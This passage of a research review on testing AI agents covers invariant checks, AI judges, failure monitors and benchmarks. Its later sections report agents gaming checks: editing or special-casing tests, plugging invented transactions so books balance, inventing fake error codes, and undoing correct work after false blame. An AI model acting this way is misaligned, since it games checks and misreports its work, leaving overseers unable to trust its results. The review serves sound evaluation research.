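Given one faulty video and one without faults, RoboProbe gives the faulty one the higher score 95.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 4 Argon alone. But it also flagged 12.3% of the real recordings, in which objects can't have vanished or multiplied. One possible cause is that the tracker loses an object behind the robot's arm and later mistakes it for a new one. At that false-alarm rate, if only 5% of videos were faulty and RoboProbe caught them all, about 70% of its alarms would be false.

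In *Memobench*, the camera turns away from an object and then comes back, while something continues to happen to the object out of sight. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Memobench*, tested ten video models on 360 such scenes. Their main measure of memory is a reappearance score:

share of frames with the object detected × average confidence of the detector

The score covers only the frames in which the object should be back in view. The best model, HunyuanWorldPlay, scored 0.582. Low detector confidence also reduces the score, so this doesn't mean that the object was present in 58% of those frames.

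LTX-Video had the third-highest score, 0.330, partly because it hardly moved the camera. The object never left the picture, so the model's memory wasn't tested. A model can do well on a persistence check this way, just as an agent that never updates its list can pass a continuity check. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score alongside a measure of whether the camera followed the requested path. The detector also looks for anything that matches a description, such as "a red ball", so the score can't show whether one red ball has replaced another.

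Most of these measurements depend on something other than a rule and the video being tested:

| Measurement | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' ranking | Human judgments |
| Zhang and colleagues' similarity scores | Reference footage |
| RoboProbe's persistence check | Gemini as a judge, and human labels to set the cut-off |
| Memobench's reappearance score | A detector, and times that people marked on reference footage |
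| Memobench's pixel comparison | Reference footage |
| Memobench's camera score | The camera path from the reference footage |
| Memobench's yes-or-no questions | Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge, and reference footage to filter the questions |

None of them is label-free. Reference footage serves as an answer key, and when a model acts as judge, its output takes the place of the key. The tracking half of RoboProbe comes closest to being label-free because its three events follow from the rule that objects persist, but the program still needs a cut-off.

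### When something really has changed

These checks raise false alarms mainly when a fact has legitimately changed, and almost any fact worth tracking can change. When a new claim conflicts with the ledger, the claim may be wrong, the ledger may already have been wrong, or the fact may have changed without anyone recording it.

Dallas's appearance in the doorway failed the check because the benchmark requires the narrator to account for each change, even a physically possible one like a minute's walk from the bridge. That rule suits a storyteller, since nothing happens in the story unless the narrator makes it happen. An agent at the bicycle shop can't see everything that happens between two notes, so the same rule would produce many false alarms there.

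A tester can reduce false alarms by checking each fact according to how it can change. A bike's frame number never changes, so if two records give different numbers, at least one is wrong. Its owner changes only through a sale, so if the log includes every sale, a change of owner with no logged sale should raise an alarm. Its location can change at any time, so the tester can reserve alarms for moves that were impossible in the time available and ask for evidence of other moves.

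Even a careful auditor can mistake a change for a contradiction. Human experts reviewed the auditor's results for 100 GPT-4o-mini stories in Ma and colleagues' benchmark and disputed four of the fact conflicts. All four were borderline cases where something had changed or a character had learned something. With about 25 turns per story, that is roughly one false alarm per 600 replies. The review doesn't show how many contradictions the auditor missed.

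Even a low false-alarm rate matters when a single alarm stops a run, because false alarms accumulate over many replies as they do over many checks. If a check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each correct reply, it would stop 63% of flawless stories within 100 turns.

Video checks can penalise change as well. One Memobench score measures how closely the returning object resembles the first frame. If an ice cube melts while the camera is turned away, a correct video should show a puddle, which would lower the score.

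An outdated ledger can cause errors as well as reveal them. Zhu and Yuan (2026) found this in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, which tested seven models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each model a standing rule at the start of a conversation and later checked whether it still followed the rule.

In the main test, 79 of 875 replies failed to satisfy both the rule and the user's latest request, and 47 of those failures came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 of the 79 cases, the model could still state the rule when asked in a separate copy of the conversation. A check that compared the model's stated rules with a ledger would have passed those 70, so a tester has to check the replies themselves.

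Zhu and Yuan then had the user change or cancel the rule partway through. In one conversation, the model had to end every reply with "END" at first and with "DONE" later. Each of the seven models went through five such conversations under three conditions. In two of the conditions, the prompt included a ledger of the rules in force, which was out of date in one and correct in the other.

| What the model had | Followed the old rule | Responded correctly to the change |
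|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 1 of 35 (2.9%) | 33 of 35 |
| The conversation and an outdated ledger | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 7 of 35 |
| The conversation and an updated ledger | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |

The models handled the change almost perfectly when they had only the conversation. The outdated ledger led them to enforce a rule that the user had already replaced, and the updated ledger helped them get only one more reply right than the conversation alone. A ledger might help more in longer conversations, but this test provides little evidence of a benefit.

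In this experiment the ledger was part of the prompt, but a checker would keep it outside the model. An outside checker with the same outdated ledger would flag every reply that correctly ended in "DONE". Carvalho and colleagues describe a system that, when a check fails, corrects the reply before the customer sees it. If that system's log were missing a recent purchase, the system could replace a true statement about the order with a false one.

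So the ledger has to be updated before the check runs, using the user's messages, tool results or some other source besides the claim being tested. If the agent's latest claim is itself recorded as a change, the check will never find a contradiction.

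## How do invariant checks compare with AI judges and statistical monitors?

Instead of writing rules, a tester could ask a second AI model to read the agent's log and decide whether anything went wrong, or train a program on runs that went well to flag new runs that look unusual. Either method might catch errors that no rule covers.

An invariant check needs a person who knows what must be true and a log to test the rule on. An AI judge needs no training, but each verdict takes at least one model call and can be wrong. A statistical monitor needs a set of runs that someone has already established were healthy.

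*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared rules with a monitor on the same agent runs and measured an AI judge on a different set of runs.

### Totals, required calls and tool results

Suppose an agent has to report the total price of three items, and its price tool returns $14, $23 and $8. Dubey's three checks would work like this:

- The total check adds up the results that the agent received and compares the sum, $45, with the total that the agent reported.
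- The coverage check goes through a list of the calls that the task requires and confirms that each one is in the log.
- The tool-result check compares each result with the forms that the tool can return, such as a name followed by a price. It can raise an alarm as soon as a result arrives, while the total check has to wait for the answer.

Each check catches a different mistake:

| What goes wrong | Agent's total | Total check | Coverage check | Tool-result check |
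|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent adds the prices wrongly | $54 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The agent never looks up the third price | $37 | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| The tool returns garbled text for the third price, and the agent leaves that item out | $37 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| The tool returns $5 instead of $8 | $42 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

None of them catches the last mistake, because $5 is a plausible price. Dubey considers such errors impossible to detect from the log alone. A tester would need an independent record, such as the supplier's price list.

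The tool-result check raised no false alarms on 1,825 healthy runs. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had corrupted the information reaching the agent and 44% of those with a planted loop, but no other kind of planted fault. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, the alarm came within one step of the fault.

### A monitor that adds up surprises

Dubey's monitor turns each step of a run into a list of numbers that describe the text, the model's uncertainty about its words, and the action, including how long it took and whether it produced an error. The monitor learns to predict the next step's numbers from healthy runs, and a large prediction error counts as a surprise.

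Some failures develop slowly, and no single step looks strange. The monitor therefore keeps a running sum:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ)

Here z_t measures how surprising step t is compared with healthy runs, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm goes off when the sum exceeds 2, and z_t is 0.7 at every step. No single step comes near 2, but the sum grows by 0.2 each time and passes 2 at the eleventh step.

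Like Daikon's learned rules, the monitor can wrongly treat a pattern that was common in past runs as a requirement. It also needs time to accumulate evidence. On planted faults, it outperformed a simpler detector that scores each step separately by 9 percentage points when at most three steps remained after the fault, and by 40 points when nine or more remained.

### The same runs, checked both ways

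The main comparison used 120 runs, of which 63 gave the right answer and 57 failed. Dubey repeated it at a higher temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. The checks came from studying failures in the first 120 runs, so those runs were not a fair test of the checks. Dubey then collected another 120 runs on different tasks of the same kind and applied the checks unchanged.

| Runs | Failures caught by the total check | With the coverage check | Failures caught by the monitor | False alarms, checks | False alarms, monitor |
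|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 60% | 96% | 54% | 0 of 63 | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Higher temperature | 65% | 96% | 40% | 0 of 38 | 6 of 38 (16%) |
| Later set, checks unchanged | 54% | 93% | – | 0 of 64 | – |

In the first set, the total check caught only about three more failures than the monitor. The two differ more clearly in false alarms. If only 5% of runs failed, about 14% of the monitor's alarms would be real. The checks raised no false alarms in 64 correct runs, but that is too few runs to prove that they never would. A check with a false-alarm rate of 4.6% would still raise none in 64 correct runs about one time in twenty, and only about half of its alarms would be real at the same 5% failure rate.

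In the later set, the checks together caught all 36 arithmetic errors but only four of the eight cases in which the agent made something up. In a separate test, Dubey provoked agents into inventing figures, and the checks caught all 26 inventions.

The checks also worked without changes on Llama 3.1 8B, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on ten correct runs. The correct runs matter because a check that rejected everything would also have caught all the failures.

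These results come from one author's study of simple tasks, many of them with simulated tools. The agents mostly ran on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with three to eight billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. A stronger agent would probably make fewer addition errors, which the total check catches best. When Khattab and colleagues tested much stronger models on cryptocurrency accounts, wrong accounts were far more common than wrong amounts, and a total check can catch only wrong amounts.

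### Which rules are really invariants?

The total check applies an invariant, because in any task a correct total equals the sum of its parts. The coverage check depends on the task, because somebody has to list the calls that the agent must make. That list is a small answer key for the agent's method, though not for its answer. In the first set, Dubey's checks caught about 21 of the 57 failures only because of this list.

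Task-specific rules can also reject acceptable work. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a support desk where an agent handles refunds. One rule required the agent to follow the standard steps in an exact order. It caught all 50 planted wrong lookups and passed all 100 correct runs, but those correct runs came from a script that followed that order.

Mohammadi then tried the rule on 60 runs by a real model, Qwen2.5 14B. The rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the basic rules had passed. In 25 of them, the agent had referred the case to a person more than once. In 17, it had done so without first checking whether the customer was eligible for a refund. The written procedure requires that check before any money moves, and no money had moved in these runs. A looser version of the rule that allowed extra steps still flagged those 17.

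*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a testing tool for agents, has a similar example. An agent searches a catalogue before fetching a product, although its instructions allow only the fetch, and then describes the product correctly. The workflow's owner has to decide whether the extra search matters. Checking that $14, $23 and $8 add up to $45 requires no such decision.

### What an AI judge catches

Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts. It detected 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. These figures come from different data than the results for the invariant checks, so they don't show which method performs better.

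The judge and the monitor missed different kinds of failure. The judge caught all 21 cases of an agent drifting away from its goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information, while the monitor caught all the corrupted cases. It might therefore make sense to run the monitor all the time and call the judge only when needed. In a simulation, this took 6% as many judge calls as judging every step. But with the judge's measured accuracy, it kept only 43% of the detections, about half of what Dubey had calculated by assuming a more accurate judge.

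Mohammadi's study directly compares rules and judges. It used 100 correct runs and 300 copies of correct runs that each had one planted fault, such as a refund without an eligibility check or a false promise to the customer.

| Evaluator | Faulty runs flagged | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fixed rules | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, shown only the request and reply | 61% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, told to check every step | 86% | 0% |
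| Llama 3.1 8B, told to check every step | 99% | 100% |

The last row shows why a detection rate means little on its own. Llama 3.1 8B flagged nearly every run, whether or not it contained a fault. To correct for this, Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

For Llama 3.1 8B, Δ was about zero. It was also zero for the judge that saw only the reply, on the four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. That judge flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, but it flagged the originals just as often.

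The best judge beat the rules mainly by catching all 50 cases of a fault that no rule covered, in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy. But the judge caught only 18% of the false promises, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the log. The rules caught none of these because they didn't check the reply.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) reports a similar comparison for agents that work with medical records. A rule-based checker caught 71% of 416 planted faults, a majority vote of six AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. The judges were open models, the largest with 120 billion parameters.

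| Planted fault | Checker | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Agent ignores a laboratory result | 100% | 85% |
| Agent skips a required laboratory check | 100% | 95% |
| Agent misreports a value from the record | 70% | 35% |

The last row is the closest to a tracking error, and the rules did twice as well there. Ghafouri also read 40 explanations that judges gave for passing faulty runs. In nine of them, the judge identified that the reported value contradicted the record but still classified the run as safe.

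The 97% figure is incomplete because the checker's real false-alarm rate is unknown. Ghafouri used the checker to select the correct runs, so it could not raise a false alarm on them. The individual judges wrongly flagged between 1% and 14% of the correct runs.

When fixed checks and an AI judge disagree, neither can serve as ground truth. In *AgentCheck* (2026), which tests how agents cope with faulty tools, the two disagreed on some runs. *AgentCheck* bases its final verdict on the checks and uses the judge only to help with diagnosis.

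### Sending a failed run back

A check that names the broken rule also gives the agent information it can use to correct its answer. Dubey took the 55 failed runs that the checks had flagged in the first set, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let the agent continue with different messages. Dubey graded the new answers against an answer key that the agent never saw. Each figure is an average over three attempts.

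| Message to the agent | Runs recovered | Model calls per recovery |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a fresh attempt | 16% | 14.7 |
| Which check failed | 45% | 6.4 |
| A general request to check again | 36% | 5.8 |
| Which check failed, with the figures | 36% | 8.1 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 7.2 |

The first row matters because a model may succeed on a second attempt by luck. Naming the failed check did much better than a fresh attempt, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 2,000 tries. Dubey tested five kinds of message, and this was the only one with a clear benefit after correcting for the five comparisons. That doesn't prove it is better than a general request to check again, because Dubey compared each message only with the fresh attempt.

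The message with the figures contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 runs, yet the agents recovered in no more runs with it than with the message without figures, so they weren't simply copying the answer. Tumpati and colleagues' feedback on balance sheets, by contrast, always included figures that a model could copy.

Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. It spoiled no correct answers because the checks had flagged no correct runs. The monitor would have sent 11 correct runs back for another attempt, and some of them might have come out wrong.

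When a tool is broken, retrying gives the agent the same bad result, so Dubey's system never tries to repair a run that fails the tool-result check. It refers the run to a person or another system.

### Invariants that a model has to judge

Some requirements are easy to state but hard to program, such as that an agent's action should fit the purpose it has just given. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, call these neural invariants and built a system, AgentScope, to check them. An agent breaks this one if, at any step t,

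not aligned(purpose_{t−1}, action_t)

In this rule, "aligned" stands for a yes-or-no question put to a language model. Unlike a true invariant, a neural invariant can therefore fail on a correct run if the model answers wrongly.

AgentScope first turns the log into a graph in which each step has a stated purpose, action and result. It then runs a separate check for each of ten kinds of failure, including repeated steps, ignored instructions and claims about earlier results that don't exist. The ten kinds come from the researchers' study of failed runs and from earlier classifications. Finally, a model picks the suspected failure that best explains the bad outcome.

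Bi and colleagues measured how often AgentScope found the exact step where a run went wrong, and compared this with asking the same model directly, either about the whole run at once or step by step. For the direct questions, the table gives the better of the two results, on runs where nobody supplied the correct solution.

| Model | Planted failures: AgentScope | Planted failures: direct question | Existing hand-built set: AgentScope | Existing hand-built set: direct question |
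|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 9% | 22% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | 31% | 3% | 22% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 18% | 26% | 16% |

AgentScope did much better on the planted failures, but Bi and colleagues had planted them using the same ten categories that AgentScope checks for. On the existing set, its advantage was smaller and disappeared with GPT-5.1. This is partly because people had usually labelled the first mistake in those runs, while AgentScope looks for the most damaging one. Every run had failed, so the tests could not measure a false-alarm rate.

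The checks are also slow. With GPT-4o, AgentScope took about 25 seconds and 7 model calls to check a four-step run, and about 750 seconds and 242 calls to check a 120-step run. The search for repeated steps took the longest because it compares many pairs of passages.

Some of this work doesn't need a model. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) recommends separating rules that a program can check exactly, such as whether a tool call has the right format, from rules that need judgment. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), a language model writes rules once for each field of work and an ordinary program applies them to every run, so a judge needs only one call per run.

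### Detectors that learn from failures

Dubey's monitor learns only from healthy runs. Other detectors also learn from failed ones, which requires labels.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in agent runs so that they could label where each error was. They started with 34,436 good runs, changed one step in a copy of each, and had a language model write the rest of the run as if the error had happened. This gave them 31,742 usable faulty runs. Human reviewers agreed with the labelled location in 94.5% of the 500 examples they checked. The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, to detect whether a run contains an error and identify the step where it occurs.

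The trained model, TrajAD, scored 82% on a combined measure of detection, compared with 70% for the same model before training. It also identified the faulty step in 54% of cases, up from 6%. Half of the test runs contained an error, so a larger share of its alarms would be false in work where errors are rare.

Liu and colleagues trained a version of TrajAD without examples from simulated physical tasks, such as household chores, and then tested it on those tasks. It detected errors about as well as a version trained with those examples (83% compared with 84%), but it identified the right step less often (38% compared with 53%). The errors in the test were planted by the same method as those in training, so the results don't show how well TrajAD would find errors that agents make on their own.

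In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on about 43,600 runs from four benchmarks to predict, after each step, whether the run would soon fail. The monitor needs only a verdict on whether each past run succeeded. When they set its alarm to go off in about 10% of successful runs, it warned of 56% to 93% of failures before the run ended, depending on the benchmark.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was also asked to predict failure within the next three steps, without any training for the task. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of risky and safe moments, it scored between 0.08 and 0.45, while PrefixGuard scored between 0.56 and 0.84. These scores don't show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be a poor judge of errors, because predicting when a run will end badly is a different task from finding a mistake the agent has already made.

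Outcome verdicts can be misleading labels for training a detector. Huang and colleagues wrote five rules for a simulated shop, one of which lets an agent cancel an order only while it is pending. Of 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successful, 21 broke at least one rule. A detector trained on outcomes would treat those 21 runs as examples of good work. But the rules could not replace the detector, because 75 of the 94 failed runs broke none of them.

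### What each method costs and how far it transfers

| Method | Source of rules or labels | Cost | Evidence of transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey's checks | A person who knows the tools and the required calls | No model calls | Worked on new runs and another model, with the same kind of task |
| Dubey's monitor | Healthy runs from the same agent | Under a millisecond per step, after 1.7 seconds of training | Failed on another model until retrained |
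| Mohammadi's best judge | A written procedure in the prompt | About 10 seconds per run on one workstation | One simulated support desk |
| AgentScope | The researchers' list of ten kinds of failure | 25 to 750 seconds per run | Mixed results on an existing set of failures |
| TrajAD | Planted errors | Training, then regular calls to a small model | Detected planted errors in a new field, but located them less well |
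| PrefixGuard | A success or failure verdict for each past run | 2 minutes to 2 hours of training, then no language model calls | Not tested on new tasks or agents |

Dubey's monitor takes little compute to run, but it depends heavily on the agent it was trained for. A version trained on Qwen2.5 7B and moved to Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks and tools, did no better than chance at telling failed runs from healthy ones and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy runs. It worked well again after retraining on Llama's runs. Changing the model, tools or temperature could therefore require collecting a new set of healthy runs.

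Its performance on other researchers' data was also uneven. On one benchmark, it still scored failed runs higher than healthy ones most of the time, but it detected only 4.8% of failures with an alarm threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed eleven detectors of compromised or abnormal agent behaviour, including TrajAD. Six had no test on a different benchmark or setting, and the other five had only a partial one.

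A total check uses the same arithmetic for every model, so it needs no retraining for a new agent. But a new task requires a new list of necessary calls, and a new tool requires a description of what it can return. A shop that runs the same bookkeeping job every month can write these in an afternoon and keep using them when it changes models. For an assistant that gets a different request every hour, nobody would have time to write the lists, and an AI judge may be the only practical choice.

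## What happens when an agent is asked to satisfy the check?

In Dubey's repair experiment, the agent had to try again after failing a check, and an answer key it never saw showed whether the new answer was right. A business usually has no such key and may tell the agent to keep working until the books balance. The agent can then pass by finding its mistake or by changing the record until the sum comes out right.

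Suppose the agent in the canned-drink shop never recorded the purchase of 24 cans, so its total is 24 short. If it finds the invoice, it will correct the storeroom figure from 15 to 39. But it could also raise the machine's figure from 13 to 37. The total is then 52 and the check passes, although two figures are now wrong instead of one. The first error e gave a residual of w·e = −24, and the agent has added a second error p with w·p = 24, so that

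w·(e + p) = 0

Accountants call an entry like this a plug.

Plugs make a pass less informative even if the agent's work improves overall. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and a check catches 30 of them with no false alarms. Of the 970 runs that pass, 20 are wrong, or about 2%. If every agent must instead continue until the check passes, and half of the 30 that failed correct their mistake while the other half add a plug, all 1,000 runs pass and 35 are wrong, or 3.5%. The number of wrong records falls from 50 to 35, but the tester has no alarms left to investigate.

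Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. Even an honest agent that keeps making changes until the check passes may reach a wrong answer the check can't detect before it reaches the right one. Similarly, thieves who knew about the guards on smart contracts could have adjusted their attacks to get past some of them.

### A pendulum that never moves

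Rushdi, in *When LLMs Solve ODEs*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, examined how six leading language models solve differential equations. Such an equation gives the rate at which something changes, and a numerical solution, or trajectory, lists its state at each moment. Rushdi proposes two checks that don't require the correct solution. The conservation residual R measures how far a quantity that should stay constant, such as energy, drifts during the trajectory. Step consistency S measures whether each short stretch of the trajectory obeys the equation. One simple way to calculate them is

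R = largest value of |E(t) − E(0)| / E(0)

S = largest value of |xₜ₊₁ − Φ(xₜ)|

E is the energy, xₜ is the state the model lists at step t, and Φ(xₜ) is the state the equation gives one step later. Both should be close to zero.

A frictionless pendulum about a metre long takes two seconds to swing across and back. If someone releases it from 10°, it should be at −10°, on the opposite side, five seconds later. The table shows five trajectories that a model might give, in steps of a tenth of a second.

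| Trajectory | R | S (angle only) | Angle after 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0° | −10° |
| Never moves | 0 | 0.49° | 10° |
| Runs 10% slow | 0 | 0.31° | 0° |
| Each swing is 10% wider than the last | 61% | 0.06° | −12.7° |
| Starts from 5° instead of 10° | 0 | 0° | −5° |

The trajectory in which the pendulum never moves conserves energy perfectly. So does the slow one, because the real pendulum passes through every combination of angle and speed it lists, only earlier. S shows that both are wrong. A pendulum at rest at 10° should have fallen to 9.51° a tenth of a second later, but the first trajectory still has it at 10°.

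These examples match two of the three types of failure Rushdi identifies. In trivial-invariant collapse, the trajectory satisfies the conservation law in a way that makes the law uninformative, as when nothing moves. In phase drift, the timing is wrong. R can't detect phase drift, but it detects the third type, catastrophic divergence, in which the trajectory goes wildly wrong.

Rushdi compared S with the true error using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely. Within each model's answers, ρ was between 0.77 and 0.99. When Rushdi left out one task at a time, it was between 0.81 and 0.90. So S is good at identifying the worse of a model's answers, although a ranking doesn't show which value of S separates right answers from wrong ones. Some models' errors also varied more than a thousandfold between runs of the same prompt, so one good answer from such a model is weak evidence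 that the next will be good.

Rushdi then asked the models to preserve the conserved quantities. Some responded with trajectories that preserved them but were wrong. These would score well on R because the models had been asked to preserve the quantities.

S is harder to satisfy with a wrong answer, because a trajectory is correct throughout if it starts in the right state and every step follows exactly from the one before. But the tester has to check the starting state too, since the pendulum released from 5° passes both checks. Tolerances can also let errors through. If the tester ignored step errors below 0.1°, S would miss the pendulum whose swings keep growing, while R would catch it easily.

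The tester also needs the right equation. *On the post-hoc Evaluation of PDE Discovery* (2026), a review of programs that infer equations from data, gives an example of an inferred equation that has zero residuals but completely misses the true physics. If a model supplies both the equation and the solution, the solution can satisfy the equation even when both are wrong.

Office work has no differential equation, but replaying the event log does a similar job to S.

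### Books that balance every month

AccountingBench, which the research group Penrose Labs published in July 2025, gave language models a year of financial data from a real software company and had them close its books month by month. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of certified accountants' balances after the first month, but later in the year they differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

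Yet the models had consistently passed the benchmark's reconciliation checks. Comments on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News discussions, quote Penrose's explanation that a model could pass by inventing transactions or bringing in unrelated ones to make the numbers add up. Penrose's instructions had explicitly forbidden this. One commenter replied that human bookkeepers also often create entries to make their books reconcile.

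Besides using plugs, models put transactions in the wrong categories and recorded some before they had fully understood the source data, then struggled to correct them. These errors also contributed to the gap, so the 15% doesn't measure how much the models gamed the check.

These models are now well over a year old. In April 2026, the accounting software company DualEntry tested ten newer ones (*Claude Opus 4.7 Dethrones GPT-5.4 on Accounting AI Benchmark*, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7 came first, scoring 92% on classifying transactions and writing journal entries but only 50% on closing the books at month-end. That was a different test, so the scores don't show whether newer models still use plugs.

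### Tests that no honest program can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming directly by altering the tests for programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For example, one test might require a function to return 4 while another requires it to return 5 for the same input. The models were told to follow the written instructions, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong. No program that followed the instructions could pass the tests, so the share of tasks a model passed was its cheating rate.

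When asked to repair real software with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and o3 49%. Some models edited the tests. In one case, GPT-5 passed two tests that required different values by creating an object that counted as equal to any piece of text.

A bookkeeping agent faces a similar situation if a bank statement shows a payment that nobody kept paperwork for. The agent can easily make the books balance even though it can't honestly explain the payment.

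Zhong and colleagues also tried several ways to reduce cheating:

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, on short programming problems | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions, on software repairs | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| One attempt instead of several with feedback | Average of all models | 38% | 33% |
| An option to stop and call for a human | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
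| An option to stop and call for a human | o3 | 49% | 12% |

Wording alone had a very large effect on short problems but a modest one on software repairs, which are closer to the long tasks that agents do. Limiting models to one attempt lowered their success rate on ordinary repairs from 83% to 80%.

### Records beyond the agent's reach

An independent record limits what a plug can hide. In the shop, a hand count would find 13 cans in the machine, not the 37 in the agent's altered record. In AccountingBench, the independent record was the accountants' figures, which revealed errors in books that had passed their own checks.

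Zhong and colleagues found some evidence that restricting access also changes what agents do. When they made the tests read-only, Claude Opus 4.1 cheated much less, because it had mostly cheated by editing tests. Other methods still worked, such as writing a program that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Similarly, a bookkeeping agent that can't alter the bank statement can still invent an invoice to match it.

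In a simulation, the tester can keep the true state of the world out of the agent's reach. *Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) simulates a food delivery company whose records fill 235 tables. The agent sees the records but not the underlying facts, such as which couriers stole orders. If it bans accounts for fraud, its score depends on the losses the bans prevent in the simulation, minus the revenue lost from wrongly banned customers. Records that are consistent but wrong wouldn't improve that score. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of 14 models, scored at least 95 out of 100 on 34.8% of the tasks. This method works only in a simulation, though, because it needs the hidden facts as an answer key.

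An event log is an imperfect safeguard, even if the agent can't edit it. *Hearsay* (2026) examined 395 unaltered records written by the software that runs coding agents, and found that 33 would mislead a reader. Most of the 33 left out tool calls, and some attributed the software's own text to the model.

### A second check, kept out of sight

A second check helps if it catches errors the first one misses, as S does for R. In the shop, the agent would still fail a check on the storeroom alone after adding its plug to the machine's figure. But an agent that knows about both checks can try to satisfy both. Rushdi's correlations come from using S as a measurement, so they don't show how well it would work if agents were asked to satisfy it.

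The tester could therefore hide the second check. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but the models did worse on ordinary tasks because they lost useful feedback. A compromise is to show some checks and hide others.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tested that arrangement on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system. The agent could see tests of individual features, such as three separate database commands. The hidden tests combined the same features, for instance in a query that used all three commands. The measure of gaming was

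Δ = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a gap of 43 to 48 percentage points. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none eliminated them, and giving agents more attempts didn't reliably help. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests.

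Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as gaming, which is too broad, because an agent that honestly builds three features but fails to make them work together would also produce a gap. The study is better evidence that hidden checks find faults that visible checks miss than of how often agents cheat.

A hidden check also loses its value if the tester keeps telling the agent the results, because after enough rounds of "still wrong" the agent can work out what the check requires. The tester can avoid this by using the hidden check only to accept or reject the finished work, or by writing a new one after each failure.

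### Permission to report a mismatch

Of the responses considered here, giving the agent the option to call for a human has the best evidence. It sharply reduced cheating by GPT-5 and o3, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. It reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1, and all these results come from programming tasks. Letting a bookkeeping agent report "does not reconcile" is a reasonable extension, but the effect could be much larger or smaller.

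Agents without such an option may make something up. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026), by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, studied agents under rules that no honest reply could satisfy. The agents invented explanations, such as fake error codes, and kept doing so once they had started.

The agent also needs to be able to say that a complaint about its work is wrong. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave 14 recent models correct work, or had them produce it, and then falsely blamed that work for a later problem. The agent couldn't access the facts that would settle the matter, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, spoiling correct work in 60% of runs. Stronger models often spoiled the work even after finding evidence that supported it.

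In one case, a teammate blamed wrong totals on a change to the code that handled money. Claude Sonnet 5 replied that it didn't think the requested fix was right. Qwen-3.5-9B reported that it had fixed the month-end reconciliation problem, although the original work had been correct.

A false alarm from an invariant check puts an agent in a similar position. An agent told to remove a difference caused by a payment in transit may make a correct entry wrong. Mao and colleagues used messages, files and project instructions rather than sums that didn't match, so their rates may not apply to such alarms. But Tumpati and colleagues also found that models named fewer real contradictions after seeing differences in their own balance sheets.

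An agent could also overuse the option and report a mismatch whenever the work was difficult. To detect this, a tester could mix accounts that balance with accounts that can't, which only requires removing an invoice from some balanced accounts. A good agent should balance the complete accounts and report a mismatch in the others. Zhong and colleagues used the same principle to compare ordinary and impossible programming tasks.
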